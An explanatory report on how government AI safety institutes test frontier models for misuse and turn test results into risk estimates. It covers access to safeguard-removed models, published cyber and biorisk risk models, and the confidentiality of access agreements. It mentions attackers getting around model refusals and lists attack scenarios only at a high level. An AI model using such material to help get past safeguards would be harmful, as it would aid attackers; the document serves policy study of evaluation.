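# Government AI safety institutes and the estimation of AI misuse risk: what confidential access shows and what can be published

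## What the institutes are and what a misuse risk estimate contains

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most advanced AI models (frontier models) and advise ministers and officials on the dangers they find. Two of the best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which date from November 2023. Much of their work is pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a developer releases a model. A large part of that testing concerns misuse, which means people deliberately using an AI system to break into computer networks, commit fraud, or make biological or chemical weapons. The institutes see things in these tests that outside researchers do not, and they cannot publish all of it. Whether this confidential access produces better estimates of misuse risk than public data allow is an open question.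 The answer depends on what the institutes can see and what goes into a risk estimate.

### The two institutes

The British government set up its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, around the time it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The institute built on the work of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The department argued for a state body partly because the companies that built frontier models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could check the results. It also argued that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This argument is an early form of the claim that confidential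 access improves estimates of misuse risk.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament that month, the government said the institute would test models from any country, whether closed or open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their parameters. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up AISI's parent department, and the government assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*.

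The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of this kind. Its *About* page, in a version from June 2026, gives funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and its advertisement for its next director, *Director AISI*, puts the whole organisation at about 200 people. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. The institute also has close ties to the intelligence services. When Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, his interim predecessor, Adam Beaumont, returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

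The US AI Safety Institute began under an executive order of President Biden, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI. In the department's announcement, he said the new centre would support American innovation and also hold commercial systems to national security standards. In autumn 2026 the name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The institute was called CAISI during most of the events relevant to this report.

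CAISI has far less money than AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would double that, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the current operating budget at $15 million, so the exact figure is uncertain, but AISI's budget is several times larger on either number. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The same article describes an unsettled leadership: one director lost the job within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told the AP that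 CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), had relayed a report that three senior officials were to be moved there.

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. The founding paper states that AISI is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions, and will not certify any system as safe. It describes information-sharing as voluntary. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons in May 2026 whether it was time to review "our voluntary approach" to examining models before release. In the US, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary. Developers therefore choose which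 models the institutes examine early, in what form, and for how long.

### What a tester can see

"Access" can mean several different things. A tester who gets a model two weeks early with every safeguard on may learn less about its abilities than one who gets it later with the safeguards off. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm: training it to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account controls.

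| Layer of access | What it adds | Do AISI and CAISI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model as customers get it, safeguards on | Yes, like everyone else |
| Early access | Time before release | Yes, where the developer agrees |
| Safeguards-removed model | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Often |
| Reasoning text | The working a model writes out before it answers | Depends on the developer and the test |
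| Developer's internal results | The company's own tests, training details and usage records | In part |
| Classified threat intelligence | Who is planning attacks, and with what skill | Through partner agencies of their own governments |

The evidence is strongest for early access and for access to models with safeguards removed. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions matter because when a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), testers cannot tell whether it would have succeeded. An attacker who later gets around the refusal will find out before they do.

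Reasoning text also helps testers tell whether a final answer is wrong because the model lacked the skill, made one slip, or held back. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, similarly told the Associated Press that checking only an AI agent's end result can miss a serious mistake made during the long tasks that agents carry out by themselves. Neither NIST's announcement nor AISI's description of its own access mentions reasoning text, so it is safer to assume that testers may get it than that they routinely do.

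Similar caution applies to developers' internal results. The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which is more than an outsider has but could mean anything from regular conversations to seeing unpublished tests. AISI appears to have even less access to usage records, since its *Our Research Agenda* lists analysing real criminal prompts, in partnership with developers and police, as a future objective.

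The institutes get threat intelligence from other parts of government. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the wider national security community. CAISI leads a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and from the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI's formal remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, though its agreements with developers also support testing in classified settings.

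An institute in this position is a partial insider, with some confidential access to a model or its developer but without the developer's full knowledge or freedom to act. The developer knows how it trained the model and can run another month of tests, alter the safeguards or postpone the release, while an institute can only recommend these steps. However, the institute may know more than the developer about potential attackers, because a company does not ordinarily see what intelligence agencies know about them.

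### From a test result to a risk estimate

A misuse risk estimate is a statement of how likely or how large the harm from malicious use of an AI system is, together with its uncertainty. The reasoning behind it runs as a chain. Some number of people want to do a particular kind of harm. Each makes some number of attempts with the model, and some of those attempts get past the safeguards. In these, the model's help raises the chance of success by some amount, and each success does some amount of damage. For one kind of attack over one year:

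expected harm = number of malicious actors × attempts per actor × share of attempts that get past safeguards × added chance of success with AI × harm per success

In symbols, E = N × a × s × Δp × h, where Δp is the chance of success with the AI system minus the chance with only the tools available otherwise, such as a search engine. This difference is one measure of uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the system than without it.

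As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each attempt an intrusion five times in a year, one attempt in ten gets past the safeguards, the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%, and each success costs the victim £200,000. Then 500 attempts get through, the model adds 15 successes, and the expected extra harm is £3 million. If a better test shows that the model raises the chance of success to 8%, the estimate doubles. If the police find that there are 10,000 such people rather than 1,000, the estimate rises tenfold, and no test of the model could have revealed how many there were.

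Model access mainly helps estimate two terms. A model with its safeguards removed helps estimate the added chance of success, and the safeguarded version helps estimate the share of attempts that get through. For crime, AISI and its government partners wrote a set of requests for technical help, reworded them many times, ran them on a variety of models and had another model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI notes that the test used only text and single exchanges, and measured only compliance. An attacker who rephrases and tries again would do better than the results suggest.

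The other three terms depend mostly on facts outside the model. Estimates of the number of malicious actors come from crime figures, incident records and intelligence. Attempts per actor might come from a developer's usage logs, if the developer shares them. Harm per success depends on the victims and their defences. Classified intelligence may help estimate all three, but an institute gets it by being part of a government, and an agency with no access to any unreleased model could supply it just as well.

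How much access can help therefore depends on where the uncertainty sits. Suppose the plausible range for the number of actors spans a factor of 100, so that the top figure is a hundred times the bottom one, and the same holds for harm per success, while the other three terms each span a factor of 10. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the width W of the final range follows from the widths w of the separate terms:

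log W = √[(log w₁)² + (log w₂)² + … + (log w₅)²]

In base-10 logarithms the five widths are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 11, the square root is about 3.3, and the final range spans a factor of roughly 2,000. If testing gave the institute perfect knowledge of both the safeguards and the added chance of success, the squares would add up to 9, the root would be 3, and the range would span a factor of 1,000, about half as much. Testing would help much more with a new kind of model that nobody has examined, because the added chance of success might itself be uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The range would then start at about 23,000, and the same tests would bring it down to 1,000.

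The formula treats its terms as separate, a simplification that matters for the comparison. A more capable model may also increase the number of actors by drawing in people who would never have tried before. AISI plans to study this by comparing how much progress less skilled people make on cyber tasks with an AI model and with the internet alone. A full estimate would add up many chains of these terms, one for each combination of actor and attack.

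Model tests mostly produce capability results, which are measured scores or success rates. A model might complete 60% of the steps in an attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for testing attacks. That figure is only one input to Δp, because the range may lack the defenders a real network has, the operator may be an expert, and a skilled person might have managed most of the steps unaided. In AISI's agenda, converting test results into risk estimates is a task in itself. AISI's cyber team identifies harmful scenarios with security partners, works out which abilities each would require and how expert the attacker would have to be, and builds frameworks for relating test results to real-world risk.

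Even as a measure of ability, a score depends on how hard the testers tried. AISI had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by the time of its agenda, but it says such tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so it also has specialists probe models by hand. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises an AISI briefing on how tests with a small computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is. The headline conflates capability with risk. A test that understates capability also understates risk only if the other terms in the estimate stay the same.

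### What counts as a better estimate

"Better" can mean more accurate, earlier, or narrower in range, and confidential access may deliver one of these without the others.

Accuracy is how close an estimate comes to what actually happens, and it is the hardest of the three to check. Serious misuse is rare, victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet, and nobody observes how an attack would have gone without the AI system. A useful warning can also end up looking wrong, because AISI reports weaknesses to developers, and if the developers fix them, the harm may never occur. In practice, the fairest check is often to take a single term of the estimate and see whether later tests by other people, or real incidents, support the institute's result.

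Whether an estimate came early is much easier to judge, because this requires only the dates of the test, the release and the first comparable public evidence. Early warning was part of the original purpose, and the founding paper expressed the hope that evaluations would provide it. But an estimate can reach ministers early and reach a hospital that has to defend its network late or never. AISI lists informing decision-makers in the British and American governments as one of its main ways of having an impact, and it says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods.

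A narrower range is valuable only if it contains the true value. Repeating a test that uses little computing power many times will give a narrow range around a figure that is too low, and AISI's warning about computing budgets is a reason to raise the upper end of any estimate built on such a test. Outsiders also cannot compare ranges when a body publishes a score but no range for the resulting risk.

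The natural comparison is with a public-data model, which is a misuse risk model built only from published benchmarks, incident records, expert judgement and developers' reports. Those reports include system cards, which developers publish with an AI model to describe its tests and safeguards. Once an institute publishes a result, it becomes public data that anyone can put into the formula. The institute's remaining advantage is that it knew the result sooner and knows what it left out.

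## Misuse risk models built from public data

An outsider can quantify misuse risk by splitting an attack into parts, estimating each part and multiplying the estimates, or by asking experts directly how likely the final harm is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the first method for cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) used the second for epidemics. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Both studies relied on published test results and expert judgement.

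### Splitting an attack into parts

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. They chose combinations that had been common in the past, seemed realistic and would probably benefit from AI. They graded attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

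| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Smaller firms and regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations that hold a lot of data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them on |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, shops, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
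| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Small infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Large infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| Most capable states | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

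For each scenario, Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They left out the remaining term in the formula introduced earlier, the share of attempts that get past safeguards, and assumed that attackers had full use of the AI system, because determined people could still get around the safeguards on frontier models.

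They also worked out the whole product twice, once with AI and once without. In symbols, with 1 for the values with AI and 0 for the baseline:

added risk = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × a₀ × p₀ × h₀)

This version allows for AI drawing in new attackers or making each success more damaging, as well as improving the chance of success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data out. They kept the tactics whose failure would end the attack, and estimated the chance that each would work if the one before it had. In an invented example, an attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about 33% of the time overall. If AI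 raises the chance of success at each step to 90%, the overall figure rises to 59%. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who slightly overestimates the chance of every step will greatly overestimate the chance that the attack succeeds.

Baseline figures came from police forces, government cyber agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and most covered the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario.

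### From a benchmark score to a probability

The weakest step in any such model is the inference from a test score to a real attack. Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those hackers solve in competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty (for Cybench, by how long the fastest human team had needed) and measured an AI model's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

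Nobody has data that connect solving a Cybench puzzle with breaking into a company, so the researchers asked people to estimate the link. They asked how likely a particular attacker would be to succeed with a particular technique against a particular target, if the attacker had an AI model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. SaferAI describes the method in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, on the forum LessWrong.

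The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For every question, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and answered again. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, ran the discussion. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, this one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round.

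Murray and colleagues turned each answer into a probability distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible annual losses. Each draw used only one expert's answers, so one expert's pessimistic estimates were not mixed with another's optimistic ones. The result can support statements such as "there is an X% chance of more than $Y in damage a year", which a benchmark score alone cannot.

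Doing this for all nine scenarios with human experts would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where both methods were used, the simulated experts' probabilities came within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

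### Results and limits of the cyber models

The study compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when AI could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, most for amateur phishing, and was significantly higher still at the hypothetical level. None of the four factors explained the increase across all scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

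Murray and colleagues plotted these increases as multiples of the baseline, with a bar showing the middle half of the simulated outcomes. In the scenario with human experts, a few extreme outcomes raised the average above that range. The spread grew in almost every scenario as AI became more capable. The authors call the numbers illustrative and advise against using the exact values to make decisions.

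Two of the results show why that advice is sensible. The largest increase at the 2025 level was for phishing, but neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The simulated experts based this increase on existing AI models' ability to write personalised emails and research their targets. The estimate may well be right, but the benchmark scores contributed little to it.

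The other odd result is that AI appeared to *reduce* the risk from state espionage and from ransomware against large firms. Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest is statistical. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the team used a distribution with this average:

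average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Overconfidence alone can make a risk appear smaller. Suppose a ransom payment could be anything from 10 to 200 units and is most likely to be 20. The average is about 48. If an estimator keeps the same best guess but lowers the top of the range to 30, the average falls to 20.

Murray and colleagues list many limits in their paper. They did not model how defenders would respond, treated each step as a simple success or failure, and could not handle entirely new kinds of attack. Asking experts for averages may also miss rare catastrophes. The most important limit for comparing outsiders with institutes is that much of the baseline data is not public. In particular, figures for how often each step succeeds against each type of defender are rare. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could use a more privileged dataset, like one that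 researchers drew from Google's threat intelligence. Early access to an AI model would not fill this gap, because the missing facts are about attackers and victims.

In the comments on SaferAI's LessWrong post, one critic questioned splitting an attack into parts to estimate its damage. The critic argued that multiplying separate factors misses two effects: attackers make many more attempts when a method is profitable, and defenders spend more when they are losing money. An expert asked directly for the final damage can, on this view, account for both. The critic thought asking directly would work especially well when experts knew more about an AI model than just its benchmark scores, and gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, as an example of a model whose scores were a poor guide to its likely impact.

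SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario, and the answer does not show where the risk comes from. It conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and that treating the factors as independent was another. It plans to add cyber ranges, incident records and transcripts of what AI models do during tests. The critic maintained one objection, which I think is strong: if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, the organisers' choice of model hides the disagreement.

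An institute tester who has spent weeks with an unreleased model knows much more about it than its scores. If the critic is right, that tester's direct forecast should be more accurate than a calculation from benchmarks. SaferAI would like to run both methods side by side but has not yet had the time or money.

### Asking experts for the final figure

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters directly for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then repeated the question under 13 hypothetical advances in AI, and again with measures to reduce the risk. This kind of model uses a benchmark score as a condition. Respondents estimate how likely the epidemic is if an AI system reaches that score by early 2026. They weigh the number of attackers and the attackers' chance of success privately,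 without giving separate estimates of either.

The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, those measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk, which suggests that the safeguards term missing from SaferAI's models could matter a great deal. But the forecast does not separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of DNA screening.

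The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval for the median, which indicates how precisely the survey located the middle answer, not how much the experts disagreed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a better idea of this disagreement. It reports a later survey by the same organisation, which asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold range across the middle half of the panel.

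Experts also misjudged how soon AI would reach the conditions in the questions. Most of those in the first study did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. With that condition met, the first panel's forecasts, taken literally, implied an annual risk of 1.5%, yet the second panel, which answered after that date, still gave 0.3%. The two panels had different members, and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the answer if anything. The second panel may not have known about the result, or experts may take a test less seriously once an AI model has passed it. In either case, the fivefold increase is better evidence of what experts thought about a hypothetical than of the risk in 2028.

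### How a test result changes a forecast

The second survey also provides rare evidence of how better test data affect a risk estimate. Before a laboratory trial with novices finished, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

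A fivefold error about novices' success moved the final estimate by only a third. Similarly, the forecasters expected the median outbreak risk to roughly double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. One reason is that the question included accidental releases from laboratories, which depend little on novices' skills. Another is that a successful attack requires more than laboratory skill.

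The forecasts moved closer together after the results came out, but Parry and colleagues note that the participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the change cannot all be attributed to the trial. Specialist knowledge did not help much with predicting the trial's results. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to succeed, while the median superforecaster expected 16%. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions, but the comparison is a reason to be careful about treating a specialist's impression of an AI model as a risk estimate.

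Some of the AI models in the trial had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Outsiders can sometimes get results from this kind of testing too, and in this case they used the results to revise a public forecast.

### Other public models

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines the two approaches. It uses historical cases, expert judgement and the past frequency of similar events to convert test results into estimates of risk. In its main scenario, AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a separate study finds that AI also has a significant effect on the operational side of an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected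 deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives about 2 million deaths per epidemic, a figure that no test of an AI model could supply.

For cyber attacks, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models a single scenario in depth, in which AI helps attackers develop self-spreading, data-destroying software similar to WannaCry and NotPetya. Its authors say that few published models explain how AI cyber capabilities might lead to harm. SaferAI's planned additions would build more directly on the nine models of 2025, since they would replace some of the benchmark scores with evidence closer to real attacks.

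### An invented example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much an inside test could add to a model of this kind. Between 300 and 3,000 people each attempt a certain attack twice a year, and all can fully bypass the safeguards. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed. Public data suggest that 2% to 10% succeed with AI, so AI raises the success rate by 1 to 9 percentage points.

The lowest estimate is 300 × 2 × 0.01, or 6 added successes a year. The highest is 3,000 × 2 × 0.09, or 540, which is 90 times as many. If an institute tests the model before release and narrows the success rate with AI to between 5% and 7%, the range becomes 24 to 360, and the highest estimate is 15 times the lowest. The table also shows the range if threat intelligence narrowed the number of attackers to between 800 and 1,200.

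| Evidence | Attackers | Success with AI | Added successes a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 300–3,000 | 2%–10% | 6–540 | 90 |
| Public data and inside test | 300–3,000 | 5%–7% | 24–360 | 15 |
| Public data and threat intelligence | 800–1,200 | 2%–10% | 16–216 | 13.5 |
| All three | 800–1,200 | 5%–7% | 64–144 | 2.25 |

These are outer bounds. A value of 540 requires both the number of attackers and the effect of AI to be at the top of their ranges, which is unlikely if the two are independent. Under the previous section's square-root rule for combining uncertainties, the public range spans a factor of about 24, and the inside test reduces that to about 10. This improvement is smaller than the drop from 90 to 15 suggests.

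Almost all the uncertainty that remains after the test is about the number of attackers. Estimates of that number still span a factor of 10, while estimates of AI's effect span a factor of only 1.5. Threat intelligence could narrow the first range, and an institute with inside access to both test results and threat intelligence would be able to estimate the risk far better than one with access to only one of them.

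In SaferAI's nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so knowing the exact chance of success would still have left much of it. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%.

Whether the narrower range is useful depends on the decision. If officials would act on any threat that added at least 20 successes a year, the public range would leave them undecided, but they could decide to act based on the inside test because its lowest figure is 24. If their threshold were 100, the inside test would leave them undecided. The range of 5% to 7% also helps only if it contains the true rate against real targets.

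### Whether the institutes publish estimates of their own

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published its own estimate of the probability of harm from misuse or of the expected loss. A figure in a technical annex would be easy to miss, and either institute may have given one to ministers or officials in private. The institutes mostly publish capability results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives success rates on software tasks and compares AI models with human experts in chemistry, biology and cyber security. AISI also commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants on how access to AI affects what less skilled attackers can do. The trial, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, comes closer to measuring a term in the risk formula.

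Without a published estimate, nobody can compare an institute's forecast with an outsider's for the same harm over the same period, or check later which was closer. Comparisons therefore have to be between individual terms of a risk model. An outsider could take SaferAI's ransomware model, replace the experts' guess for one step with an institute's measurement, and see how far the range of annual losses narrows. A success rate alone would be of little use for this, because SaferAI's questions specify the attacker's skill and the type of target. The institute would also have to describe who operated the AI system, what defences they faced and how much computing power they used.

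## The access agreements and what they stop the institutes from publishing

The terms on which a developer gives an institute access to a model partly determine whether the institute may publish the test details that outsiders need for their risk models. No text of the American agreements appears to be public. The British government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of them mentions publishing test results. The documented reasons for withholding details are therefore mostly disclosure law, the dangers of the material itself and government policy.

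### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding. NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Findings about an American company's model could therefore reach British officials, but NIST did not explain what those officials could see or repeat. Earlier that year, the two governments had agreed to share information, develop tests together and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership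 on Science of AI Safety*.

CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. They cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part and regularly give feedback through the interagency TRAINS group. NIST said the agreements were meant to encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand international competition in AI.

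NIST said it had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda. Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said which terms had changed.

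Without the texts of the access agreements, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may read a report before publication, remove passages or block it. Nor can they tell who owns the results or how long any duty of confidentiality lasts. Research contracts between companies and outside laboratories often let the company check a draft for trade secrets, but that does not show that these agreements do.

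Within a week of the announcement of the 2026 agreements, the Commerce Department had removed its page about them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first produced an error message and later led to CAISI's website. NIST's site carries an announcement with the original date, so the deletion did not hide the agreements' existence.

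Separately from these agreements, President Trump ordered federal agencies in June 2026 to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before anyone else. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it, although it was not classified. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and sued them on 1 September.

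Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access, and explicitly excludes classified material. It also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed with the government in late June to limit distribution of its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy did not sue NIST, so CAISI's own agreements with developers might remain unreleased even if the suit succeeds completely.

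### The British memoranda

The three British memoranda are public in full, but they are mainly about economic policy. Large parts cover public services, data centres or scientific research, and each has only a few sentences about AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department at the time, signed all of them.

In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and AISI agree to continue researching the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentative, stating that the existing partnership with AISI "may" expand to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Of the three, only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions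 access to models. It gives AISI "priority technical access" for the memorandum's 36-month term but does not define the phrase, which could cover anything from a model with its safeguards removed a month before release to an ordinary account a day before.

| Agreement | Date | Is the text public? | Access described | Clause on publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Apparently not | Major new models, before and after release | Unknown |
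| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | Apparently not | Tests before release, assessments afterwards | Unknown |
| UK with Anthropic | February 2025 | Yes | Continued research collaboration | None |
| UK with OpenAI | July 2025 | Yes | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None |
| UK with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Yes | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | None |

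The Google DeepMind memorandum comes closest to having a confidentiality clause. It requires both sides to follow data protection law and to sign a separate agreement before they process personal data between them. This protects the people the data describe, but not a company's secrets. None of the three memoranda gives the developer a right to review AISI's reports or settles who owns the results.

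However, another clause suggests that the public text may not be the whole arrangement. The Google DeepMind memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any existing or future binding agreements", and the other two contain similar wording. A developer and AISI could therefore also have a binding non-disclosure agreement, but the memoranda do not show whether one exists.

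UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also announces a research memorandum that provides for shared data and joint publications, beginning with work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects. The memorandum shows that the company is willing to publish with AISI, but a company that co-writes a paper has read and accepted it before it appears. An independent test report would need a rule that lets AISI publish without the company's acceptance.

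Governments also agree to share information with each other, and an institute that learns something from a foreign partner may need that partner's consent before publishing it. Besides its American partnership, the UK signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026. The two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities, risks and testing practice, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

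### Four reasons for silence

AISI set out its general policy in February 2024. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024), a summary for the trade association techUK, reports that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and would publish selected results, subject to restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. These restrictions have different motives, and they differ in who can lift them and in how much they distort public estimates of risk.

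| Reason | Typical material | Who can lift the restriction | What might end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's confidential information | Model parameters, training methods, internal test results | The developer | The developer publishes it |
| Secrecy of the institute's tests | Questions, marking schemes, layouts of cyber ranges | The institute | The institute retires the test |
| Help to attackers | Working exploits, ways past safeguards, laboratory advice | The institute and its security partners | Someone repairs the flaw, though some hazards are permanent |
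| State classification or instruction | Threat intelligence, classified results, anything officials decide to hold back | Ministers and officials | Declassification or a change of policy |

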